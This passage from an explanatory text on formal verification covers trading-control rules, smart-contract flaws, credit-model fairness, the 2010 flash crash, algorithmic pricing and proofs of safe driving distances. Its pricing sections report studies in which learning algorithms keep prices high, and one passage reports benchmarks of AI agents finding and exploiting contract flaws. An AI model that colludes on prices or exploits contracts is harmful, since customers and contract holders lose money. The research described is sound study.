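The law already required Knight to have such a limit. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which first applied in July 2011. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an obviously wrong price or size.

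Engineers can express much of that as properties and prove them. The rule's other requirements apply to the people in charge. The broker must keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot leave them to a customer or an exchange. It must review their effectiveness at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

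Knight carried out these duties badly. In its first assessment, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one desk accidentally traded on test data, Knight fixed only that problem. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and he did not notice the difference. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The duties made it easier to hold the firm responsible, but they did not prevent the loss.

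The rule also requires "appropriate" thresholds without giving a number. If a small broker set its limit at $1 trillion, the invariant would still hold, but it would protect nobody. Poorly chosen limits are common in practice. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds for their type of business, could not show why they had chosen them, or let a trading venue set them. Others exempted certain types of order from their price checks. Software can ensure that no order skips a check and that a temporary limit increase expires on time. Someone who knows the firm's business and capital still has to choose the limit, and even a well-chosen limit does not control the market-wide effects of many firms' algorithms trading at once.

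### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers digital money. Mistakes in the code are expensive because anyone can look for them, the program pays out automatically, and victims often cannot reverse the payment. Contracts are also well suited to verification because they are usually short and their most important data are exact numbers on the blockchain.

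A typical property is that a transfer never changes the total number of tokens. Suppose a contract reads both people's balances, then subtracts the amount from the sender's and adds it to the recipient's. If Ann has 50 tokens and sends 10 to herself, the contract reads her balance twice as 50, stores 40 as the sender's new balance, and then overwrites it with 60 as the recipient's, so she gains 10 tokens. A verifier would find this case because it has to check every combination of sender and recipient, including when they are the same person. In 2020 an attacker used a flaw of this kind to create about $8 million worth of tokens on a lending service called bZx.

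A verified contract can still lose money if the property it was proved to satisfy leaves out something important. Maker, another lending service, lets borrowers deposit digital money as security and issues them Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the security loses too much value, the contracts auction it. Maker's developers had formally verified its core contracts. On 12 March 2020, the price of ether, the main form of security, fell by more than 40%, and the Ethereum network became so congested that many bidders could not get bids through. A few bidders won about $8 million worth of ether with bids of zero.

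The auctions followed their rules, under which a sole bidder wins. The designers had relied on competition between bidders to produce a reasonable price, but the code could not guarantee competition. How to respond was a matter for governance, and holders of Maker's voting token later gave bidders more time and decided against compensating the borrowers who had lost their ether.

AI systems can now find many flaws in contracts without a formal specification. In December 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that AI agents, working in simulation, had examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws and found two new ones. In February 2026 OpenAI and two partners released EVMbench, a set of 120 flaws from past security audits. The best agent at detection found 45.6% of the flaws, and the best result at exploiting them was 72.2% on a selected group. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026)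 added 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026 to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training. The detection results were unstable, and a different model came first at exploitation.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger collection of real attacks, using copies of the blockchains as they were when each attack happened. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them. Repair may be harder because it has to stop the attack without breaking anything the contract is supposed to do, while an attack only has to work once. The top agent's exploitation attempts cost an average of $2.39 per case, cheap enough for both attackers and defenders to check many contracts. Newer models probably do better at all three tasks.

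Such a search is a form of testing, so it cannot replace a proof. But agents can look for ways to make money that the proved property doesn't cover, such as winning an auction with a bid of zero. A developer with money at stake has good reason to use both proof and search before launch, while mistakes are still easy to fix.

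## Finance: credit models and markets of learning algorithms

A matching program is correct if it follows the exchange's rules, and anyone who has the orders can check this. A credit model uses facts about an applicant, such as income and existing debts, to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). It has no such rules to follow, so its correctness depends on how well it estimates something that has not happened yet.

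A single loan can't show whether a model's estimate of default risk was good. If the model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right. A lender can learn more by checking many loans together. Among 1,000 borrowers rated at 5%, about 50 should default, and if the defaults were independent, more than 70 would be very unlikely. But a recession can push many borrowers into default at once, so 90 defaults could be due to the recession rather than a bad model. Lenders also never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

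### What a proof can show about a credit score

Engineers can still prove things about the model's formula. The usual example is monotonicity: if two applicants differ only in income, the one with the higher income never gets a worse score. A simple credit model computes

z = b − w × income + u × debt

and converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability rises whenever z rises, so as long as w is not negative, extra income can never increase it. The proof covers every possible applicant, including combinations of income and debt that never appeared in the lender's data.

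A neural network trained on past loans may sometimes give an applicant a worse score when only their income rises. If higher scores are better, engineers can prevent this by requiring the first layer's weights on income, and all the weights in later layers, to be zero or more. With these weights and ReLU activations, raising income can never lower the score. Alternatively, a verifier can run two copies of an ordinary network side by side and search for two applicants who differ only in income, where the one who earns more gets the lower score.

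Monotonicity guarantees less than applicants might expect. Suppose someone leaves an employer after six years for a job that pays $10,000 more. Their income rises, but their time with their current employer drops to zero, so their score may fall without violating the theorem. A model that rates everybody at 5% is also monotone, even though it is useless.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Suppose a lender turns the model's estimates into yes-or-no predictions, where a positive prediction means "will default". It applies them to two groups of 1,000 borrowers. In group A 20% will default, and in group B 40% will. The lender wants the predictions to be equally reliable for both groups, so it makes sure that 80% of predicted defaults are right and that the model misses 30% of defaulters in each. The rest is arithmetic:

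| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 200 | 400 |
| Defaulters the model flags (70%) | 140 | 280 |
| All borrowers it flags | 175 | 350 |
| Flagged borrowers who would have repaid | 35 | 70 |
| All borrowers who would have repaid | 800 | 600 |
| False-alarm rate | 4.4% | 11.7% |

A reliable borrower in group B is therefore almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A. In general, let p be the share who default, v the share of positive predictions that are right, and m the share of defaulters missed. The model correctly flags a fraction p(1 − m) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the fraction who repay, 1 − p, gives the false-alarm rate:

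f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017, in a study of tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. If p differs between the groups while v and m are the same, f must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

The lender could instead aim for a false-alarm rate of 4.4% in both groups. If it still missed 30% of defaulters, about 91% of the people it flagged in group B would default, against 80% in group A, so a flag would imply a higher risk of default in group B. The lender would also need a more accurate model for group B, because with its current model it can reduce false alarms only by flagging fewer people, and then it will miss more defaulters.

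A program can check any of these measures on a set of past loans, but it can't determine which one the lender should equalise. False alarms hurt people who would have repaid, while missed defaults cost the lender money and leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay. The law narrows the choice. For instance, US lenders may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex, which generally rules out separate thresholds for each group. The equation also takes the default rates as given, although group B's may be higher partly because lenders charged its members more in the past.

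### The flash crash of 2010

So far the difficulty has been to say what one model should do. Markets add another, because programs that each work as designed can do damage together. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

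1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and were soon reselling them rapidly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
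3. All this trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster while the price was falling.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to rise.

The program sold everything in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours. A proof that the program kept to 9% of volume would not have helped, because high volume did not mean there were plenty of willing buyers. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that also contributed to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

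The five-second pause worked as a runtime guard for a whole market without requiring the exchange to know how anyone's program operated. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. Someone still has to choose how far a price may move before trading stops, because too tight a limit would interrupt trading when prices move on real news.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

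The selling program followed a fixed rule, but programs that learn their own rules can also produce a bad market, less noticeably and for as long as they run. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method.

In each period both firms choose one of 15 prices, knowing only what each charged in the period before. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation s and each price a, the algorithm stores an estimate Q(s, a) of its long-run profit, which comes to 3,375 numbers. When it charges a and earns a profit π, it updates one of them:

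new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × the highest Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. It picks prices at random at first, then gradually shifts to picking the price with the highest estimate. The algorithms exchange no messages and have no instructions to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They measured profit on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, what the firms would earn if they acted as a monopoly. Average profit was between 70% and 90% across the whole range of settings. With three or four firms, it was lower but still substantial.

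High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had learned badly. Economists usually call high prices "collusion" only when firms sustain them by punishing anyone who undercuts them. So the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The researchers also made the algorithms short-sighted, so that the prospect of punishment should no longer deter price cuts, and at one setting the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Rounding prices to the 15 allowed values could by itself account for a gain of about 12%.

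### Whether the algorithms punish each other

A replication published in October 2026 confirms the high prices but disputes the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market. On average, prices ended up about 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A forced price cut again led the rival to cut its price, and prices then recovered. The researchers then switched off learning and ran further tests:

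- They forced one algorithm to raise its price, which no cartel would want to punish. The rival's price fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a cut.
- They paired algorithms that had trained with different partners. Prices fell to about 13% of the way to the monopoly level.
- They calculated the most profitable way to exploit each partner. A price cut lasting one period did not pay in 92% of pairs, but the best long-term plan raised profit by an average of 17.5%.

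In 914 pairs of algorithms, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Prices would therefore have recovered from any disturbance, whether or not the algorithms had learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms stop experimenting before they discover which price cuts would be profitable.

This seems to contradict the original study, in which about half the sessions at a representative setting ended with each algorithm playing a best response to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single price changes, while theirs allows a whole new strategy. They also stopped training after a fixed time. When they trained five pairs until behaviour was stable, as the original study had done, the average gain from the best plan was smaller but still 10.4%. Five pairs are too few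 to settle the size of the gain.

The dispute matters for remedies, although customers pay the high price either way. If high prices depend on a particular pair of algorithms, a new competitor or a retrained program could lower them, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues put their algorithms in new pairs and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

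Both studies use a very simple market, and there are good reasons to doubt that real markets behave the same way. The 2026 replication found that with 200 possible prices instead of 15, prices rose only 23% of the way to the monopoly level. The original algorithms also learned slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or 97 years if prices changed once an hour. Slow learning is a weaker objection to newer methods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests the soft actor-critic, a more advanced learning algorithm, and finds that it reaches collusive prices much faster in some runs.

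Some pricing software may not need to learn any strategy to arrive at high prices. Suppose two shops tend to raise their prices at the same time, and each estimates demand while ignoring the other. Neither loses many customers, so each concludes that its customers hardly care about price and raises its price again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple methods that estimate demand and then set the best price can systematically produce high prices without threats or punishments.

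The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews this research and reports that margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. This pattern fits the simulations, but it doesn't show how the software kept prices up. The petrol study also had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software.

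### When trading algorithms hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simulated financial market. Its Q-learning traders have some information about an asset's true value. They trade alongside others who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders. A large order from an informed trader moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for all the informed traders. If they all keep their orders small, they earn more, and the market price becomes a worse guide to the asset's value.

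The algorithms learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could infer each other's behaviour from the price, and responded to a suspicious price by trading aggressively for a time. This resembles the punishment in the disputed pricing study. When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this, but the algorithms still earned more than they would have under competition because they had all made the same mistake in learning.

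For example, suppose a large order earns $10 on average but can easily make or lose $100 by luck, while a small order reliably earns about $6. A few unlucky results may push the algorithm's estimate for large orders below $6. It then stops placing them, so it never finds out that the estimate was too low. If every firm's algorithm learns this way, they all become cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Better algorithms might remove it, but the first mechanism could become more common as algorithms improve.

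### A competition law built on agreement

US law prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms. Competitors who each keep prices high without any understanding between them generally break neither rule. Firms that do agree are still liable if they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices with competitors, having written code that made his company's pricing software follow their agreement. When the US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, it could also cite the private data that competing landlords had given the company, which its software used to recommend rents.

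Two programs that learn separately leave no such evidence. Calvano and colleagues observe that policy aimed at explicit agreements would miss these programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their results make it even harder to treat two algorithms as if they had an agreement, because neither program has a rule for punishing the other.

One response would be to regulate the price itself. Engineers could easily prove that a program never charges more than a given cap, but "no more than a competitive price" is much harder to specify. Nobody observes the price that competition would have produced, and estimating it requires knowing the firms' costs and how customers would respond. A proof about one firm's program would not be enough either, because the same program priced high with one partner and nearly competitively with another. Regulators could ask firms to test their algorithms against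 unfamiliar opponents before using them. These tests would show whether an algorithm keeps prices high with those opponents, but not what it might learn later.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors have dealt with fallible models for longer than they have dealt with learning algorithms. In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced guidance that dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes several practices that deal with what a proof about a credit model leaves out:

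- **Effective challenge** means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed. Such a person might ask whether the training data includes a recession.
- **Validation** assesses the model's design and assumptions, and compares its predictions with what happened. It normally comes before the model's first use.
- **Monitoring** looks for signs that customers, products or market conditions have changed since then.
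- **Aggregate risk** arises when several models depend on each other or share data and assumptions. If a bank's mortgage and capital models both assume that house prices will rise, they will go wrong together.

A bank can review the aggregate risk across its own models, but it cannot see its competitors' models, so such a review would not have prevented the flash crash.

The guidance does not cover rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which probably describes the program behind Knight Capital's losses. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. It covers other kinds of AI, but the agencies do not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a self-taught trading program. The guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will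 not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can act against unsafe practices or violations of the law that result from poor management of models.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 rules suited generative AI badly but objects that the agencies removed them without a replacement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

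In November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and applies mostly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC (2026) suggests grading systems by the harm they could do and the freedom they have, not by how advanced they are. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. This sensibly corrects the April guidance, but the framework sets no enforceable standards either, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers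 for examiners.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks for more than US supervisors do. Its principles, in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, require a named senior manager to take responsibility for model risk. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, while the US guidance generally does not cover such methods. Euro-area banks need a supervisor's permission before using their own models to calculate capital. The EU's AI Act separately classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

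Supervisors are also preparing for failures that reviewing a single model would not catch. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The article's sources said the supervisors feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected.

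## Autonomous driving: proving safe distances and traffic rules

A self-driving car, like a pricing program, works among others that its maker does not control. The robot in the section on control systems only had to avoid a fixed wall, but a car on a motorway has to avoid vehicles that may brake or cut in at any moment. No controller can prevent every crash. For example, a car in the middle lane with others close on all sides cannot avoid a collision if they steer into it.

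Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set out to prove something weaker, that the car never causes a crash. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others. It formalises five rules:

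- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each formal RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition depends only on current positions and speeds, so the car can check it at any moment. The proper response is a way of driving that prevents a collision if the car starts it while the condition is still true. Until it starts the response, the car may drive in any way. RSS therefore fits the Simplex architecture well, with the proper response as the verified backup.

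### The following distance

When one car follows another in the same lane, the proper response is to brake. The condition is that the gap between them exceeds

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking
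- a: the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time
- b_min: the least deceleration the rear car must then achieve
- b_max: the greatest deceleration the front car is assumed to achieve

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

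Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 39.1, or about 62 m. If b_min is 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 58.5 m and the gap to about 32 m.

To see why this is enough, compare where the cars would stop if the rear car braked at b_min and the front car at b_max:

1. If the gap is at least d when the response begins, the rear car's stopping point stays behind the front car's throughout the response time.
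2. After that, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder, so its stopping point cannot move forward. The front car never brakes harder than b_max, so its stopping point cannot move back.
3. Suppose the cars touched while their stopping points were still in this order. Since b_min is less than b_max, the front car would have to be the faster of the two, unless both had stopped. But then the gap would be growing, so they could not be running into each other.

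The last step fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². With zero response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 45 − 40 = 5 m, but the rear car gains 10 m on the front car before their speeds match. Hasuo calls the assumption that b_min is less than b_max crucial. This assumption is easy to break by accident, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for self-driving cars, which they say brake better than human drivers.

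### Choosing between 62 metres and 32

The theorem holds for both gaps, but the longer one protects people better when an assumption fails. Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after the full response time. With a 62 m gap, the rear car stops about 5 m short of the wreck, but with a 32 m gap it hits the wreck at about 20 m/s.

Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long, a lane at this speed carries about 2,400 cars an hour with 32 m gaps and about 1,350 with 62 m gaps. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and leave a 101 m gap.

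Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these numbers, and some have begun to. IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes standards, cited a German rule that lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the 62 m gap to 69 m. It also cited a United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping that treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Neither rule sets all the numbers in the formula.

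### What the machine-checked proofs added

In 2022 Hasuo noted that people had proved the RSS rules only on paper, where mistakes are likely once the traffic gets complicated. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, then proved the following distance in KeYmaera X, a successor to the prover used for the water tank. They also proved the rule for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. They reported no error in the distance formula, but they had to supply details that the informal version had left out:

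- **An invariant.** The original proof follows a series of moments at which the gap is safe. The machine-checked proof instead uses the order of the stopping points, which every step preserves.
- **Stationary cars.** The response tells the rear car to keep braking until the gap is safe, but a stationary car cannot slow down any further. Without an explicit option to stand still, time in the model could not continue.
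- **A proof that the distance is minimal.** For any smaller gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. Engineers can shorten the gap only by changing the numbers or the response, for example by letting the car swerve.

The proof covers only motion along the lane. Sideways motion needs a different argument because a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping. Including tyre friction would require harder mathematics because the equations of motion would no longer have exact solutions.

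Strauss and Mitsch also derived a monitor from the model. If the gap is safe, the monitor checks that both cars' accelerations are within the assumed limits; otherwise, it checks that the rear car is braking hard enough or standing still. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. The monitor would also detect a front car braking harder than b_max, but by then the theorem no longer applies.

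*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds a fallback for cases where some assumptions fail. In its example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. One rule guarantees that the car gets there without a collision if other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car gives up the stopping place and switches to the ordinary RSS rule, which still prevents a collision. The paper's logic requires each guarantee to list its assumptions, so a reviewer can see what the fallback still depends on.

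### Writing traffic law as formulas

Traffic law also covers lights, lanes and overtaking. Researchers usually translate such rules into temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. Gφ means that φ is always true, and Fφ means that φ is true at some point from now on. A following-distance rule could be:

G((ahead ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → gap ≥ d)

This rule requires a gap of at least d whenever there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane that has not just cut in. The exception exists because a car that cuts in can make the gap too short through no fault of the driver behind. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so a second rule could give that driver 10 seconds to restore the gap: G(cut_in → F[0,10] gap ≥ d). People also have to choose the 10-second limit.

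Traffic rules are easy to mistranslate into formulas. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the junction. A literal translation is G(red → F stopped_at_line). A car could satisfy this by driving through the red light, going round the block and stopping at the line next time. The formula G¬(red ∧ crossing_line), which forbids crossing the line on red, is closer to the intended rule.

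Once a traffic rule is written as a formula, a program can check recorded journeys against it or reject plans that would break it. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this to a large language model that chooses driving manoeuvres. The model ranks several actions, such as slowing down in the current lane. For each action, a program computes the states the car could reach while taking that action and obeying the traffic rules. It rejects the action if at some point no such states remain, and uses a fail-safe plan if no action passes.

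The computed set over-approximates the ways the manoeuvre might succeed, rather than what might go wrong. An empty set proves that the manoeuvre is impossible, but it may be impossible even if the set is non-empty. The car therefore still needs to find an actual path, and to keep the fail-safe plan in case it can't. The result also depends on correct predictions of where other vehicles will go.

### Vague words and conflicting rules

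Rule 171 of the British Highway Code tells drivers to wait for a safe gap before moving off. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the code's junction rules into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. Rules containing the word MUST restate the law and carry penalties, while most others describe how a good driver behaves and are more open to interpretation. A translator can represent "safe gap" as a symbol, but someone still has to define when a gap is safe. Similarly, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff found in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic does not clearly define how large a safe distance is.

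RSS likewise replaces a "reasonable" expectation about the car ahead with a number, b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the legal meaning of reasonable care changes as courts decide new cases. The number in the software, however, stays the same until somebody updates it.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and a solid line forbids crossing into the next one. Designers usually rank the rules and relax the lower-ranked ones when the car cannot obey them all. If avoiding collisions comes first, obeying the solid line second and making progress third, the car waits behind the lorry indefinitely. If the last two are swapped, the car crosses the line when the other lane is clear. A program can follow either ranking, but road authorities should have a say in which one it uses.

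RSS avoids some conflicts between requirements by limiting what a car must do. The car calculates how much it may accelerate given each vehicle ahead, then follows the strictest limit. If it also had to speed up whenever a vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

### Other drivers and slippery roads

The claim that RSS prevents all crashes assumes that every vehicle follows its rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) concedes that this assumption may be false, which would reduce the value of the proof. If another driver responds badly, RSS also requires the car to take a safe evasive manoeuvre when one exists. But this manoeuvre may still fail, because the car plans it on the assumption that the other driver will carry on as before.

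Road grip raises a similar problem. Suppose rain and worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², while the front car can still brake at 6 m/s². The rear car then needs a gap of about 78 m, rather than the 62 m calculated for a dry road. If both cars could brake only at 3 m/s², about 26 m would be enough. The danger comes from the difference in braking, which the rear car can't easily measure. Regulators could set separate braking values for rain, snow and ice, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, but the car would still have to detect the conditions before it needed to brake.

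Even a perfect rule for following distance would address only some accidents. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite figures in which too short a distance caused 16.1% of accidents. They formalised the rules for junctions, where drivers have many more rules to follow.

### Blame and harm

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green. RSS lets the car assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

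Many drivers would slow down anyway if the pedestrian were a small child. Every driver has to make some assumption of this kind, because a car that expected everyone on the pavement to jump out would hardly move. This is the best defence of RSS, but it doesn't justify any particular assumption. To choose one, regulators need to know how often people step out and how many injuries a lower speed would prevent. A city could require stricter settings near schools, and the proofs would still hold.

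Rizaldi and Althoff argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a car proven to always obey traffic rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. Hasuo also sees clear limits on responsibility as a benefit, because open-ended liability may discourage companies from selling self-driving cars. But courts decide who is liable, and the proof shows only that the car followed the formula with the chosen numbers. A court could accept the proof and still find that a 32 m gap was careless.

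### Taking perception out of the trusted part

All these proofs assume that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they are moving. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that a guard based on RSS gets this information from the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify. A guard with simpler perception would make too many mistakes. Snowflakes, for example, reflect the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance, so a simple guard sensitive enough to detect a motorcycle might also brake for snow, and one that ignored snow might miss the motorcycle.

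Their alternative, certified control, uses the fact that checking evidence is often much easier than finding it. The main controller can use any software to select lidar readings showing that the road ahead is clear. It sends them to a small monitor in a certificate, together with the action it proposes. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave some out but cannot invent any. Before allowing the car to continue, the monitor checks that:

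- every reading is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the readings extend across the whole lane
- the spaces between neighbouring readings are below a set limit

A pulse that reached a distant point must have crossed empty space, so any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps between pulses would have blocked at least one. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its readings, this leaves too large a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

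The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an SMT solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 readings. They also tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti and stopped it when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables.

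This reduces what people have to trust, but only for a narrow property. A tall, thin pole could fit between the sensor's readings, and the monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. The sensor and the brakes still have to work. A certificate that the road is clear now doesn't rule out a car about to cross from the side. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS conditions to the certificates for such cases, but the monitor would then need evidence of how other vehicles are moving, which is harder to check than empty space.

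### RSS in products and standards

Mobileye uses RSS in SuperVision, its hands-free driving system, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025). Researchers also use RSS to judge other systems. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to define danger in motorway scenarios from an international standard. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that hand over driving functions to outside services.

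RSS has had a less direct influence on IEEE 2846, the main standard for assumptions about other road users. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* describes the standard's early stages, when the project was called "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations" and a Mobileye executive chaired it. The standard published in 2022 lists assumptions that any safety model must consider. When one car follows another, the model must assume some maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, but the standard gives no number. It sets no pass mark for any scenario, so it would not settle the choice between 62 m and 32 m. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, lists perception errors as out of scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee overall safety.

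IEEE (2026) reports that the group has since produced an amendment, published in May, that covers more scenarios and road users, and a 2025 guide that helps companies apply the standard. The guide includes methods for finding and justifying values, which leaves much of the choice to the companies. Eight companies have active votes in the group, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye. Regulators attend only occasionally, as observers.

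## Autonomous driving: perception, rare events and approval

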